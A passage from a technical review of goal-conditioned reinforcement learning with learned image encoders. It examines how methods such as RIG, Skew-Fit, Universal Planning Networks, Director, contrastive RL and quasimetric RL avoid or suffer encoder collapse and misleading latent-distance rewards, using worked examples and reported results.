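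Only this loss updates the encoder, so no gradients reach it through the reward, actor or critic. Nair and colleagues separate the training because learning to see and act at the same time takes more experience than a real robot can easily collect. They don't present the separation as a way to prevent collapse.

The reward still changes whenever the VAE trains further. RIG stores images instead of rewards, so the new encoder applies to the whole buffer at once, and the critic never trains on a mix of rewards from different encoders. The stored goals, however, remain vectors from older encoders. Suppose a puck at 10 cm had the embedding 1.0 when it was stored as a goal, and further training moves that embedding to 1.2. A puck at 10 cm now earns −0.2 instead of 0. Drawing new goals half the time limits this error, but Nair and colleagues don't measure how much remains.

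Updating the encoder during practice did not prevent learning. In one test, the VAE had no initial training and was instead trained every 3,000 steps on whatever the agent had seen. The agent still learned good policies, far better than with an untrained VAE. On a real arm, a rising latent reward went with real success at pushing a puck. The reward rose steadily during practice, and in 15 trials afterwards the puck ended up 4.5 cm from its goal on average, measured by hand, compared with 14.9 cm for an agent rewarded by pixel distance.

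### Reconstruction keeps what fills the picture

If the encoder gave every image the same embedding, the decoder could produce only one picture, a blurred average, and the reconstruction error would be large. But the KL term on its own would favour a constant encoder, because it is zero when the encoder outputs a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 for every image.

A linear VAE shows how the two terms balance. Let λ be the variance that one feature of the scene, such as the arm's position, adds to the pixels, and η² the pixel noise that the decoder allows for. Minimising the loss gives that feature an embedding variance of

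1 − βη²/λ

if λ is greater than βη², and zero otherwise. The loss therefore fixes the scale of each axis, and rewards have no influence on it. But it gives more room to features that change many pixels. With βη² = 1:

| Feature | Pixel variance λ | Embedding variance |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | 20 | 0.95 |
| Large puck | 1.25 | 0.20 |
| Small puck | 0.8 | 0 |

Suppose the arm and the large puck are each one standard deviation from their positions in the goal image. Moving only the arm into place removes 83% of the squared latent distance. With the small puck, it removes all of it, because the encoder does not represent that puck at all. (RIG's networks are deep and its decoder models pixels differently, so these numbers are only illustrative.)

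*ROLL* (Wang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) reports this behaviour in a later version of RIG. A simulated arm had to push a puck around hurdles, and the goal image showed the arm and the puck in different places. The policy lined up the arm and ignored the puck.

Their remedy was to compute the reward with a second VAE, which stays frozen during reinforcement learning. Other software first removes the background and the robot from the image, so this VAE encodes only the objects. Its latent distances tracked the object's true distance much more closely in all five tasks. The agent learned faster and finished closer to the goal in four of them, and did about equally well on the fifth, opening a door. When they put the whole-scene VAE back into the reward on the task where the arm most often hides the puck, the policy could not learn at all.

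The policy's gradients never reached the whole-scene encoder, so they did not cause the original failure.

Removing the arm from the picture also removes a puck hidden behind it. ROLL therefore adds a recurrent network that infers the puck's position from earlier frames, and this part of the reward encoder keeps training during practice. One loss penalizes changes in the output when a frame is artificially hidden, so a constant output would minimize it. A second loss prevents that by keeping the output close to the frozen VAE's embedding. With both losses, the average error in locating a hidden puck was about 1 cm, compared with 3.1 cm for the object VAE alone.

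### False signals that the goal has been reached

*Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (Lin, Baweja and Held, 2019) compared learned rewards with a reward that needs no encoder. One baseline trained an autoencoder alongside the agent, using only reconstruction loss on the images from each training batch. Its reward was the cosine similarity between the current and goal embeddings, with negative values set to zero. A second used a VAE and Euclidean distance, as RIG does.

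Their own method gives a reward of +1 if the current image is identical to the goal image and −1 otherwise. Two camera images almost never match exactly, so in 45% of training samples the method replaces the goal with the image the robot has just reached, which guarantees the agent some successes to learn from.

In simulated tests, this method performed nearly as well as an agent whose reward was computed from the true state. On the hardest task, pushing a rope into a given shape, only these two agents reached reasonable accuracy. Lin and colleagues attribute the baselines' failure to the agent exploiting states where the learned reward is high but the goal is unmet.

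Their evidence for that explanation is indirect. They report how far each agent ended from its goal, but not how often the autoencoder rewarded a wrong state. A third baseline, with an encoder trained on 20,000 random steps and then frozen, also failed on the rope, so a changing encoder isn't needed to explain that failure. They ran each experiment with only two random seeds.

They tested false signals directly in a simpler reaching task by randomly flipping some of the true rewards. The agent could still learn when a very large share of real successes were labeled as failures, but performance fell sharply when failures were labeled as successes. Part of the reason may be that failures are more common. If the arm is at the goal in 1 step out of 100, mislabeling 20% of failures creates about 20 false successes for every real one, while mislabeling 20% of successes removes only a fifth of the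 real ones.

An encoder's mistakes could do more damage than random ones. If 20% of failures are randomly rewarded as successes, a wrong state earns −0.6 on average, well below the +1 at the goal. But if the encoder gives a wrong state the same embedding as the goal, that state earns the full reward every time, and the agent can learn to go there and stay.

### A door that stays closed

The data path can produce such a merged state even when no policy gradient reaches the encoder. In the linear VAE, λ depends on how often a feature varies in the training images. Suppose opening a door changes the image by a squared pixel distance of 10, and the threshold βη² is still 1.

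| Training images with the door open | Pixel variance λ | Embedding variance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.48 | 0 |
| 19% | 1.5 | 0.34 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 0.60 |

If the robot rarely opens the door, the encoder gives open and closed doors the same embedding. A robot asked to open the door then gets the full reward for leaving it closed, so it has no incentive to collect the images that would correct the encoder. It is debatable whether this counts as tampering, because the robot's behaviour keeps the reward wrong but nothing in training favours that outcome.

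*Skew-Fit* (Pong, Dalal and colleagues, 2019), the version of RIG that Wang and colleagues tested, counters this by giving rare images more weight in the VAE's training. Each image is weighted by q(s)^α, where q(s) is the VAE's estimate of how common the image is and α lies between −1 and 0. If the estimates are accurate, α = −0.5 raises the open door's share from 5% to 19%, and α = −1 raises it to 50%. Pong and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, repeating this process spreads the goals evenly over all valid states.

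Without the weights, the goals that the VAE generated in simulation always had the door closed and often had the puck at its starting point. Pong and colleagues call this a collapse of the goal distribution. The goals lose variety, but the encoder itself has not necessarily collapsed. With the weights, the goals included different door angles and puck positions. On a real robot, RIG only began to open the door after five hours of practice. Skew-Fit sometimes opened it after three hours and succeeded almost every time after five and a half.

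### DRAG and the unexplored maze

*Imagine Beyond!* (Castanet, Sigaud and Lamprier, 2025) gives clearer evidence of how the agent's data shape the encoder. Its method, DRAG, also trains a VAE on weighted images, but the weights come from another network, which learns to give more weight to images the VAE models poorly. A penalty keeps the weights from becoming too unequal. Skew-Fit solves the same problem exactly, for each image separately, so a small change in the VAE's estimate can change an image's weight abruptly. DRAG's weighting network learns 500 times more slowly than the VAE and tends to give similar images similar weights.

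Castanet and colleagues compared DRAG, Skew-Fit and RIG in four mazes and on a simulated arm surrounded by walls. The three agents differed only in how they weighted the VAE's training images, and all used a thresholded latent reward with a tolerance of δ. The researchers judged success by true positions instead. They spread test goals evenly over the environment and measured the share that the agent could reach, which they call success coverage.

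After 4 million steps, DRAG's average coverage was about 80%. RIG could reach only a small part of each environment. In one maze, it got stuck at the first U-turn, and its VAE never learned a meaningful representation of the area beyond it. Skew-Fit often got past such bottlenecks, but its results were unstable.

RIG's embeddings almost stopped changing after a while, whereas DRAG's kept changing as the agent reached new places. Methods such as HESS try to suppress such changes, but in this comparison the stable encoder was RIG's, whose agent had stopped exploring.

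The weights also affect the goals, because each agent draws its goals from its own VAE. DRAG may therefore have done better either because its encoder separated more states or because it practised more varied goals. To test the second explanation, Castanet and colleagues added four goal-selection methods to RIG. Even the best combination averaged less than 60%. Choosing rarer goals helped only up to a point, because the VAE had no embeddings for places it had barely seen.

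The policy in these experiments gets its inputs from a delayed copy of the encoder, updated with τ = 0.05. With no delay, coverage was less stable, and with τ = 0.01 the copy changed too slowly. These results show a benefit of using a delayed copy for the policy's inputs, but the paper doesn't specify whether the reward uses the same copy.

It is also unclear how far the copy lags. The pseudocode updates it after every batch of VAE training, so with 500 batches per training round, it would catch up almost completely within each round. The written description updates it once per round, which would leave it about 20 rounds behind, or 200,000 agent steps for most of training. The written description fits better with the finding that τ = 0.01 was too slow, because with updates after every batch, even that copy would nearly catch up within a round.

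Castanet and colleagues list the thresholded reward as a limitation, because their work doesn't address how to tell when the agent has truly reached a goal. They chose it partly to avoid dense distance rewards, which can mislead an agent when the latent space ignores the layout of the environment. For example, two points on opposite sides of a thin wall look almost the same from above but may be a long walk apart. A threshold doesn't remove this problem, because if the embeddings of both points lie within δ of the goal embedding, the agent gets the full reward on the wrong side of the wall.

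## Planners and world models that differentiate through latent distance

RIG and its successors use latent distance to score what the robot has already done, but a planner can also use it to choose what to do next. If the agent has a learned model of how actions change the embedding, it can differentiate the distance with respect to the actions and adjust them until the predicted end point matches the goal embedding. This design lets gradients from the distance reach the encoder as well as the actions. Whether this leads to collapse depends on which loss updates the encoder.

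### Two loops in Universal Planning Networks

Srinivas, Jabri and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Planning Networks*, built a planner called UPN from an encoder and a dynamics model, which predicts the next embedding from the current one and an action. Given a current image and a goal image, its inner loop works as follows:

1. Encode both images.
2. Guess a sequence of actions at random, each between −1 and 1.
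3. Run the dynamics model through the sequence to predict the final embedding.
4. Compute the planning loss, which is the squared distance from this prediction to the goal embedding, and move the actions a small step down its gradient.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a fixed number of times, then output the actions.

In practice, the loss is a Huber loss, which grows more slowly than the squared distance when the distance is large. The inner loop changes only the actions and leaves the networks' weights fixed.

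An outer loop then compares the plan with an expert's actions and trains the encoder and the dynamics model on the squared difference. The gradient of this outer loss passes back through every planning step, so it does reach the encoder through the latent distance. But Srinivas and colleagues train the networks so that gradient descent on the planning loss produces the expert's actions, not to make the planning loss itself small.

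### What a constant encoder costs

A version with one action and two weights shows how much protection this gives. The cup is a distance d from its mark, so the expert's action is also d. The encoder multiplies positions by w, and the dynamics model adds v times the action a to the embedding, so the planning loss is (va − wd)².

At w = v = 0, this loss is zero for any action, so if it trained the networks, the random first guess would count as a perfect plan. The networks are instead trained on the outer loss, (a − d)², which still contains the true distance. With w = v = 0, the inner loop has no gradient and outputs the random guess. If only the encoder is constant (w = 0 but v = 1), the inner loop has a gradient, but it is the same for every goal, so the plan cannot depend on where the mark is.

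The outer loss holds the scale of the embedding only loosely, however. Take w = v, a planning step size of 0.5, 40 planning steps and distances with a mean square of 1:

| Encoder weight w | Share of the way to the mark that the plan covers | Outer loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 0.00 |
| 0.2 | 80% | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 33% | 0.60 |
| 0 | 0% | 1.33 |

Halving every latent distance barely changes the plan, because 40 steps are still enough to reach the goal on the shallower slope. With two axes, the encoder could halve the scale of only one. Every plan would still be correct, but the latent distance would understate errors along that axis. Imitating the expert therefore rules out a constant encoder in this example, but doesn't guarantee a distance that ranks states correctly.

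Srinivas and colleagues mention that a reinforcement learning loss could replace imitation in the outer loop. If the rewards came from the environment, a planner that ignores the goal would still score badly. But if the reward were a latent distance computed with the same encoder, collapse could lower the outer loss as well as the planning loss, and nothing would then prevent it.

### The learned distance as a reward

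After training UPN, Srinivas and colleagues used its encoder to reward a separate reinforcement learner, which received the robot's joint angles and velocities and, when goals varied, the goal embedding. They describe no further training of the encoder at this stage. The task was to steer a jointed arm around obstacles to a goal. For comparison, they computed the same kind of reward with a VAE and with the encoders of two ordinary imitation learners, all trained on the same demonstrations. *Universal Planning Networks* gives these success rates:

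| Method | One fixed goal | Varying goals |
|---|---|---|
| Reward from a step-by-step imitator's encoder | 0% | 0.01% |
| Reward from a sequence imitator's encoder | 0% | 4.72% |
| Reward from a VAE | 20.23% | 24.67% |
| UPN's own planner, without reinforcement learning | 45.82% | 47.99% |
| The expert that supplied the demonstrations | 46.77% | 51.1% |
| Reward from UPN's encoder | 69.84% | 71.12% |

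The encoders in the first two rows, which matter most here, also learned by predicting the expert's actions. They could not be constant either, yet their distances were useless as rewards. This fits the earlier number-line example, in which the sign of g − s is enough to choose an action but carries no information about distance. UPN has to find its actions by gradient descent on a distance, and that requirement seems to have shaped the distance.

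There is also some evidence that smaller latent distances meant better plans. On a three-jointed arm with changing obstacles and goals, one UPN succeeded 38.1% of the time with 40 planning steps and 64.44% with 160, without further training. The extra steps could only reduce the predicted latent distance, yet the actual success rate rose. They would not have helped if the encoder had collapsed.

The reward also carried over to other robots. Srinivas and colleagues trained UPN on a simple point moving around obstacles, then used its encoder to reward a four-legged robot for doing the same. The robot learned more successfully with this reward than with one based on true straight-line distance. UPN's distance had come to reflect walls, which straight-line distance ignores.

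### Random movements instead of an expert

*Unsupervised Visuomotor Control through Distributional Planning Networks* (Yu, Shevchuk and colleagues, 2019) replaces expert demonstrations, which take a lot of effort to collect, with random movements. Any sequence of actions is a correct way to reach the place where it ended, so the robot can move at random, treat the last image as the goal and use the actions it took as the target for the outer loss.

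Many action sequences can lead to the same image, and a planner trained on squared error would average them. The Distributional Planning Network (DPN) therefore starts from a random code for each action, adjusts the codes by gradient descent on latent distance, and decodes them into actions. During training, a second network derives the starting codes from the recorded actions, and a KL term with weight β, like the one in a VAE, keeps their distribution close to that of the random codes.

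This makes the protection against a constant encoder weaker than in UPN. Because the starting codes contain information about the recorded actions, the decoder can reproduce them without the images. Only the KL term penalizes this. Suppose a single action has variance 1, the two images determine it exactly, and the decoder has a fixed variance of 1. A good encoder can bring the loss to zero (leaving out constants), while a constant encoder can get no lower than (β/2)(1 + ln(1/β)). That is 0.5 at β = 1, 0.17 at β = 0.1 and 0.03 at β = 0.01. Yu and colleagues report that values of β below 1 worked better, so the settings that performed better also penalized an uninformative encoder less.

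Their encoder stayed informative. After training, they kept only the encoder and used distances in its latent space to reward a soft actor-critic agent. They compared these rewards with ones based on a VAE, an inverse dynamics encoder and, in two of the tasks, pixel distance.

- In simulated reaching, the DPN-rewarded arm came within 0.05 cm of its goal after 60 training steps, each of which used 20 samples from the simulator. The VAE and the inverse model came close but were less accurate.
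- In simulated rope shaping, the DPN-rewarded gripper left the rope about 0.05 cm from the target shape on average, over four tasks. The other three rewards failed.
- On a real arm, DPN and the inverse model did about equally well at reaching. At pushing a stuffed animal to a target, the DPN agent succeeded, while the inverse-model agent got it halfway at best.

For the rope task, Yu and colleagues also plotted latent distance along the robot's path. With the inverse model and the VAE, the distance dropped to about zero once the gripper was where the goal image showed it, even if it had never touched the rope. In the real pushing task, the inverse model assigned small distances to the first images, so it rewarded the robot for doing nothing. These plots compare latent reward with what happened, which few of the papers on policy-trained encoders do. But no reinforcement learning gradient had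 reached these encoders, so they were poor from the start rather than degraded by that training.

It is less clear why DPN's encoder represented the rope. An encoder that tracked only the gripper would also let the inner loop recover the gripper's actions, so the outer loss doesn't obviously require it to represent the rope. The comparison was also uneven, because the inverse model for the rope learned from single steps, while DPN learned from longer segments.

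### Director: a differentiable reward that training treats as a number

Agents in the Dreamer family learn a world model that turns images into latent states and predicts how actions change them. The actor and critic then train on imagined sequences of these states. *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lee and colleagues, 2022) added a latent-goal reward to this design. Its agent, Director, has a manager and a worker, like FeUdal Networks, but Director's worker is rewarded only for closeness to the latent goal.

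The world model's loss has three terms:

prediction mismatch + image reconstruction error + task-reward prediction error

The first term alone would allow collapse, but the second prevents it, as in RIG's VAE.

A separate goal autoencoder compresses each 1,024-number latent state s into a short discrete code. Every eight steps, the manager picks a code, and the autoencoder's decoder turns it into a latent goal g. The worker's reward is

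r = (g/m)ᵀ(s/m), where m is the larger of the two lengths ‖g‖ and ‖s‖

The reward equals the cosine similarity of the state s and the goal g, multiplied by the ratio of the shorter length to the longer one. Hafner and colleagues added the ratio because plain cosine similarity encourages the worker to stay near the origin of the latent space, where a small movement is enough to point at any goal. Turning from (0.1, 0) to (0, 0.1), for example, takes a movement of only 0.14, compared with 1.41 for the same turn at length 1. With the ratio, a state of length 0.1 earns at most 0.1 for a goal of length 1. This removes a shortcut that exists even with a fixed encoder, but it would not prevent encoder collapse, since the reward is 1 whenever s and g are equal.

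Every quantity in an imagined sequence comes from a network, so a program could differentiate the worker's reward all the way into the encoder. Director doesn't. Its actor's loss, leaving out a term that encourages varied actions, is

−ln π(a | s) · sg(V − v(s))

where V is the return, v(s) is the critic's prediction and sg is the stop-gradient. The critic's loss puts the same stop around its target V. The worker's reward is part of V, so neither loss ever differentiates it. The actor learns only which sampled actions led to higher returns, which closes the reward path completely.

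Gradients from the actor and critic are harder to rule out, because both networks read s and the equations show no stop-gradient there. Hafner and colleagues explicitly state only that the goal autoencoder sends no gradients to the world model. For the actor and critic, the evidence is the training procedure, which first updates the world model on its own loss, using stored images, and then uses the resulting states as starting points for imagined sequences that train the manager and worker. No step applies an actor or critic loss to the world model.

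The reward can then change only through the data path and the world model's learning. Director also avoids RIG's problem of outdated goal vectors, because it recomputes the worker's rewards from current latent states in each round of training and gets its goals from a decoder that keeps learning alongside the world model.

The results are good evidence that this encoder stayed useful. A four-legged robot with a first-person camera learned to cross all four test mazes, although the only task reward came from touching the goal object and the worker never received it. The non-hierarchical Dreamer agent crossed only the smallest maze. When Hafner and colleagues replaced the worker's reward with negative Euclidean distance, performance was substantially worse. They suspect that Euclidean distance requires the worker to match every coordinate, whereas with a product, coordinates set to zero in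 the goal don't affect the reward. Their other ablations changed the goal autoencoder and the exploration bonus. None of them let the actor's gradients into the world model, so Director's results show that the separated design works but not what would happen without the separation. *DHP* (2025), a later hierarchical agent, keeps Director's default losses for both the worker and the world model.

### Planning as Descent: when the target is also an embedding

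UPN and DPN tie the encoder to recorded actions, and Director ties it to images. *Planning as Descent* (Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares, 2025) ties its encoder to neither, and its training loss is itself a latent distance.

PaD learns from a fixed set of recordings. It was designed partly because powerful planners can exploit small errors in a learned dynamics model. When that happens, the predicted end point reaches the goal but the real robot doesn't, even if the encoder is sound. PaD avoids step-by-step prediction by learning an energy function, a network that gives low values to sequences of future embeddings that are plausible and lead to the goal.

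In training, the program encodes a recorded future, adds noise to the embeddings and takes two steps toward restoring them. Each step moves the embeddings down the gradient of the energy and passes them through a small network called the projector. The loss is the distance between the restored embeddings and the clean ones, and it trains the encoder, the energy function and the projector together.

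A constant encoder could reduce the loss to zero here, because if every state had the embedding c, the projector could output c for any input. Training on actions cannot correct this, because PaD separately trains the network that turns embeddings into actions and blocks its gradients from reaching the encoder.

PaD therefore applies a stop-gradient to the clean future embeddings to prevent representation collapse, according to a comment in the published algorithm. The encoder still learns, but only through the embeddings of past states, which are also inputs to the energy function. In the earlier linear example, a one-sided stop-gradient alone only slowed collapse. But PaD also has trainable networks between the past embeddings and the target, which can act as the predictor that SimSiam needed. The proofs for linear encoders don't cover PaD, so this analogy doesn't guarantee that PaD avoids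 collapse. The encoder's final layer also rescales each embedding, but rescaling alone did not prevent collapse in SimSiam.

Vélez García and colleagues use a second stop-gradient, between restoration steps, to keep gradients from running back through the whole sequence. They report that it makes training faster and more stable.

The PaD experiments used the single-cube tasks of OGBench, with numerical states instead of images. When trained on narrow expert recordings, PaD succeeded in 95% of trials, compared with 68% for the best earlier method. When trained on noisy recordings, it succeeded in 98%, close to the best competitor's 99%. A fully collapsed encoder could not have produced these results, because the action network would have received the same input at every step.

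None of the paper's ablations removes the stop-gradient on the clean embeddings. Changing how many low-energy plans the program chooses between had almost no effect, while planning less often lowered success, especially for the agent trained on expert recordings. Removing the projector cut success on the noisy recordings from 98% to 50%, which Vélez García and colleagues attribute to restored embeddings drifting away from those the encoder would produce for real states. Planned embeddings can drift this way even if the encoder has not collapsed. The paper therefore explains why the stop-gradient is there to guard against collapse, but does not measure its effect.

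## Contrastive and quasimetric methods: RL losses that keep goal embeddings apart

Planning as Descent needs a stop-gradient because a constant encoder would minimise its loss. In some other goal-reaching agents, a constant encoder gives a high critic loss, so that loss can train the goal encoder without collapsing it. These agents are the strongest evidence against a rule that reinforcement learning gradients must never reach a goal encoder.

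Most contrastive and quasimetric methods have no latent-distance reward. Their critic is a similarity or a distance between two embeddings, and the recorded data determine what its values should be.

### Picking out the state that came later

Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, call their method contrastive RL. Its critic is

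f(s, a, g) = φ(s, a)ᵀψ(g)

where φ embeds a state together with an action, and ψ embeds a goal. Training works as follows:

1. Take a state s and an action a from a stored trajectory.
2. Take a state that the agent reached later in the same trajectory, usually soon after.
3. Mix it with K − 1 states drawn at random from the stored data.
4. Score all K candidates with the critic, and train φ and ψ to pick out the one that really came later.

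The loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the critic gives to the right candidate after a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. As with the future-prediction loss of Nachum, Gu and colleagues, a constant encoder can only guess, so p = 1/K and the loss is log K. With K = 256, that is 5.55. (The main version from 2022 instead asks a yes-or-no question about each candidate. Eysenbach and colleagues derive the pick-one version in an appendix, and the later contrastive agents below use it.)

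Unlike a latent-distance reward, the right answer here comes from the recording, and no change to the encoder can alter which state came later.

A small example shows the direction of the gradient. Suppose action x = 1 always leads to the right-hand room and x = −1 to the left-hand room, and let y = 1 for the right-hand room and y = −1 for the left-hand room. Let φ = wx and ψ = wy, with one candidate from each room. The correct candidate scores w² and the wrong one −w², so the loss is ln(1 + e^(−2w²)). This is 0.69 at w = 0, 0.68 at w = 0.1 and 0.13 at w = 1. The gradient is zero at w = 0, so a fully collapsed encoder would stay collapsed, but from any other start training moves w away from zero.

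The optimal critic outputs the log of the ratio between the probability that the agent reaches goal g after this action and the probability that it reaches g in general. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that this is a value function, up to a constant for each goal. The corresponding reward is the probability of reaching the goal at the next step, which the algorithm never computes.

The pick-one loss doesn't constrain the overall level of an action's scores. Adding 10 to all of them leaves the softmax unchanged but makes that action look better for every goal. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore add a penalty, with a weight of 0.01, that keeps this level from varying between actions.

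### Results since 2022

In the original experiments with numerical states, contrastive RL was the only method that learned to move a block from one bin to another. With camera images, it succeeded less than half the time on this task and on a pushing task, but the competing methods made no progress on either. Adding an autoencoder or DrQ's image shifts to a standard goal-reaching agent helped on some tasks, but contrastive RL did better on all of them without either addition. Its embeddings also predicted walking distance through a nine-room maze better than the standard agent's did.

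*A Single Goal Is All You Need* (Liu, Tang and Eysenbach, 2025) reports a harder test, in which the agent always had the same difficult goal while collecting data. With a latent-distance reward, collapse is easiest when there is only one goal, but in contrastive RL the critic still has to distinguish all the states the agent visits.

The four tasks were moving a block between bins, putting a lid on a box, inserting a peg and crossing a spiral maze. Random actions never succeeded, in 600,000 attempts at each of the three robot tasks and 400,000 at the maze. Contrastive RL first put the lid on the box after 3,197 attempts. On all four tasks, it had considerably higher success rates than a version that practised on goals humans had designed to range from easy to hard.

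These results are surprising because the loss can't use the goal as a positive example until the agent has reached it. Before then, the goal's embedding is extrapolated from other states. Liu and colleagues expected the method to fail for this reason, and they have no clear theoretical account of why it works. Training the actor only on the single goal lowered performance, so they trained it on other states from the stored data.

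Later work has kept the contrastive loss and changed the networks around it. Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Conditioned Policies via Compositional Subgoal Scoring for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, mention versions with 1,000-layer networks and with built-in symmetry. In their own agent, DCP, the actor receives the direction and distance from the current embedding to that of a visited state that resembles the goal, instead of the goal's coordinates. DCP did better than contrastive RL on most measures across nine simulated tasks. On the easier of its pushing tasks, it reached the goal in 55.4% of episodes, compared with 4.4% for contrastive RL.

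### Why the actor must not train the critic's encoders

The contrastive loss prevents only its own gradients from collapsing the embeddings. The actor's loss still falls when the embedding of a state and action moves closer to the goal embedding, whether or not the action improves.

If the two-room example instead uses the critic −|φ − ψ|, the form used in DCP, the right candidate scores 0 and the wrong one scores −2w. If the agent misses a fraction p of its goals, the actor's average loss is 2wp. If this loss also trained the encoders, with the same weight as the critic's loss, then for fixed actions w would settle at ½ ln(1/p − 1), or at zero once p reaches one half.

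| Share of goals the agent misses | Encoder weight w in the long run |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2.30 |
| 10% | 1.10 |
| 25% | 0.55 |
| 50% or more | 0 |

A new agent that picks rooms at random misses half its goals, so in this example its encoders would collapse despite the contrastive loss. Collapse raises the contrastive loss by only a finite amount, and it lowers the actor's loss by more than that.

The original inner-product critic has a different weakness. Appending a coordinate with value c to every embedding raises every score by c². This doesn't change the pick-one loss but lowers the actor's loss by c², and only the 0.01 penalty would counteract it.

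All three contrastive papers keep the actor's loss from updating the critic's encoders, but not all make this equally visible:

- The code that Eysenbach and colleagues print for the actor's loss calls both encoders and contains no stop-gradient. According to their text, the gradient updates the policy, which has an image encoder of its own.
- Liu and colleagues write the actor's objective as a maximisation over the policy alone.
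- Swaminathan and colleagues mark the encoders as stopped in the pseudocode for the actor's loss. This has to mean frozen weights, because the gradient must still pass through φ(s, a) to reach the action.

Copying the 2022 loss unchanged into a program that updates all weights together would therefore remove the protection. None of the three papers describes a run in which the actor's gradient reaches the encoder, so the example above is a derivation and the guard is a precaution.

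### Quasimetric RL: stretch distances, but cap each step

*Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning* (Wang, Torralba and colleagues, 2023) uses a constraint instead of decoys. Its critic is a quasimetric, a distance that obeys the triangle inequality but can differ depending on the direction of travel. The lowest total cost of travelling between two states is always a quasimetric. A learned quasimetric consists of an encoder and a formula that turns two embeddings into a distance d and is built to satisfy the triangle inequality.

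Training makes the average d(s, g) over random pairs as large as possible, while requiring that for each recorded step from s to s′,

d(s, s′) ≤ the known cost of that step

With three states, A → B → C, and a cost of 1 per step, the constraint limits d(A, B) and d(B, C) to 1, and the triangle inequality then limits d(A, C) to 2. Maximising the distances pushes all three to their limits, so d(A, C) = 2, the true cost of getting from A to C. If the data also contain a direct step from A to C that costs 1.5, d(A, C) can be at most 1.5. Wang and colleagues compare this to pulling apart two objects joined by several chains, where the shortest chain limits how far apart they can move.

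| Encoder | d(A, B) | d(B, C) | d(A, C) | Sum to maximise | Constraints met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Half scale | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | Yes |
| Double scale | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | No |

The maximisation rules out a constant encoder. The constraint alone would allow one, because it forbids only distances that are too long. Together, the maximisation and the constraint also fix the scale of the distances, which the contrastive loss doesn't do in the two-room example, where w grows without limit.

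A quasimetric can also represent distances that differ by direction. Suppose each step back, from C to B and from B to A, has length 5. The quasimetric can assign 2 to the trip from A to C and 10 to the return. An ordinary distance must be the same both ways, so the shorter direction would cap it at 2. Wang and colleagues compared learned distances with exact ones for a simulated car that has to build up speed to climb a hill, using a 160-by-160 grid of positions and speeds. Only the quasimetric version of their method recovered the exact distances accurately, while a Euclidean distance trained with the same objective did not.

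The method provably recovers the true costs when the learned distance is flexible enough and the data cover enough of the environment. The derivation assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result. Each cost comes from a recorded reward, so the encoder can't change it.

In practice the program enforces the constraint only on average, through a penalty whose weight rises while the distances are too long. Wang and colleagues report a problem opposite to collapse. Maximising distance tends to inflate the weights of the later layers, and the penalty has to keep growing to compensate, which slows training. They therefore give less weight to distances that are already large.

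An actor that uses this distance would choose actions that reduce d(s′, g). If the actor's loss also trained the encoder, it would directly oppose the critic's maximisation of distances. With equal weights on the same pairs, the two effects would cancel, and nothing would keep the distances from being too short. If the actor's loss had more weight, the encoder would shrink toward a constant without violating the constraint. As in contrastive RL, the critic's loss can safely train the encoder only if the actor's loss is prevented from updating it.

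### DISCERN: the decoys train only the last part of the encoder

An older agent did have a latent reward, and also used decoys. Warde-Farley, Van de Wiele and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Control through Non-Parametric Discriminative Rewards*, describe DISCERN, which learns to reach goal images without an outside reward. It gets a goal from a store of past observations, acts for T steps and receives one reward at the end:

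r = max(0, cos(e(s_T), e(g)))

The reward encoder e consists of h, the convolutional network that the agent's value function uses to process images, and ξ, which maps the output of h to an embedding. The training task for the embedding is to identify which image the final state matches, out of the goal and K decoy images.

The value function's prediction loss trains h, so reinforcement learning gradients do reach the reward encoder through the critic. The goal-matching loss trains only ξ, with h held fixed. Warde-Farley and colleagues report that sharing h works well as long as the goal-matching loss doesn't train it. Their reasons for sharing h include avoiding a second convolutional network and not having to weigh two losses against each other. They don't present sharing h as a guard against collapse.

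This arrangement doesn't protect h from collapse. If value learning made h constant, ξ would get the same input for every image and couldn't distinguish goals. The matching loss would rise to ln(K + 1), the chance level, but it couldn't correct h. Meanwhile, every episode would earn the full reward of 1. A designer could monitor for this, since falling goal-matching accuracy alongside rising reward would suggest collapse.

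DISCERN also relabels some episodes, replacing the goal with a state from near the end of the episode and setting the reward to 1. This doesn't penalise collapse either, because a collapsed encoder also gives those episodes a reward of 1. Gradients can't reach the encoder through the reward, because the program stores it as a number. There is no separate actor network, because the agent mostly takes the action with the highest predicted value.

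Even with a sound h, good matching doesn't guarantee low rewards for wrong states. With nine decoys, the loss multiplies each cosine by 10 before the softmax. If the goal has a cosine of 1 and every decoy has 0.5, the goal already gets a probability of 94%, yet ending in a decoy state would earn half the full reward.

The information the embedding keeps also depends on what the agent can do. Suppose the agent can move its arm but has not learned to move a cup. Its final states then depend on where the goal image showed the arm, but not on where it showed the cup. Matching commanded goals therefore does not train ξ to represent the cup, so the agent gets no reward for learning to move it. Unlike an adversarially trained cost, this loss improves together with the policy's reward, so training can converge to a policy and encoder that both ignore the cup. Relabelled goals can counter this if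 the cup starts in different places across episodes, because its position then helps to distinguish an episode's own images from the decoys.

DISCERN nevertheless learned to reach varied goals in Atari games, simulated control tasks and the three-dimensional DeepMind Lab, so its reward encoder stayed useful even though value learning trained most of it.

### Failures that remain without collapse

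A contrastive loss penalises a missing feature only to the extent that the feature helps identify the later state. Suppose a ball moves in 1% of trajectories. Encoding whether it moved can lower the pick-one loss by at most 0.056, the entropy of a 1% event, while complete collapse can raise the loss by up to 5.55. If the ball moved in half the trajectories, the limit would be 0.69.

DCP's one clear failure fits this description. In AntSoccer, where a four-legged robot must kick a ball to a target, DCP succeeded at least once in 12.9% of episodes, compared with 22.6% for contrastive RL. Swaminathan and colleagues attribute this to a lack of early data in which the ball has moved, so the embedding learns little about the ball. Contrastive RL may suffer less because its actor receives the target's coordinates directly. Swaminathan and colleagues propose testing their explanation by adding states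 with a moved ball to the data, but leave this to future work.

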